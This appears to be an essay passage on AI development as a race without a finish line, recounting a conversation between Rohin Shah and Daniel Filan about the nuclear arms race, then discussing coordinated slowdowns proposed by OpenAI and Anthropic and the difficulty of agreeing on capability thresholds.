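Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, remarked in an interview that capabilities would keep improving, so one side could be ahead of another but could never say that it had won. Daniel Filan, also an AI safety researcher, replied that this was true of the nuclear arms race too, and that it was a sign of danger because nobody would ever feel free to slow down and test for safety.

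Shah agreed about the danger but at first disagreed about the history, because he thought a country won the nuclear race when it built a bomb it could drop on another. Filan answered that the first country's bombs gave the second a reason to build enough to destroy them, which gave the first a reason to build more. Shah had been thinking of the race to make the first bomb, and later accepted that what most people mean by the nuclear race is the long build-up that followed. He had modelled the history as a race with a finish line, whereas Filan's model resembled Richardson's equations.

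Filan's argument about safety is plausible but incomplete. A winner can rest after crossing a finish line, which nobody can do in a race without one. But a race without a finish line also gives nobody a reason to gamble on a last-minute sprint, and the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can hold back together because the game never ends. The worst case may be one in which rivals believe a decisive line is just ahead but could never agree that anyone had crossed it, since they would have a strong reason to sprint and no clear point at which to stop.

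A finish line can also mark a point at which to slow down. OpenAI has suggested that the whole field might need to decide whether to slow development as it approaches systems capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Anthropic has said it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware. Both ideas require rivals to agree on how far they have progressed. Anthropic and its evaluators still disagreed about one threshold in November, more than three months after the models in question, while progress continued at about twice its old speed.
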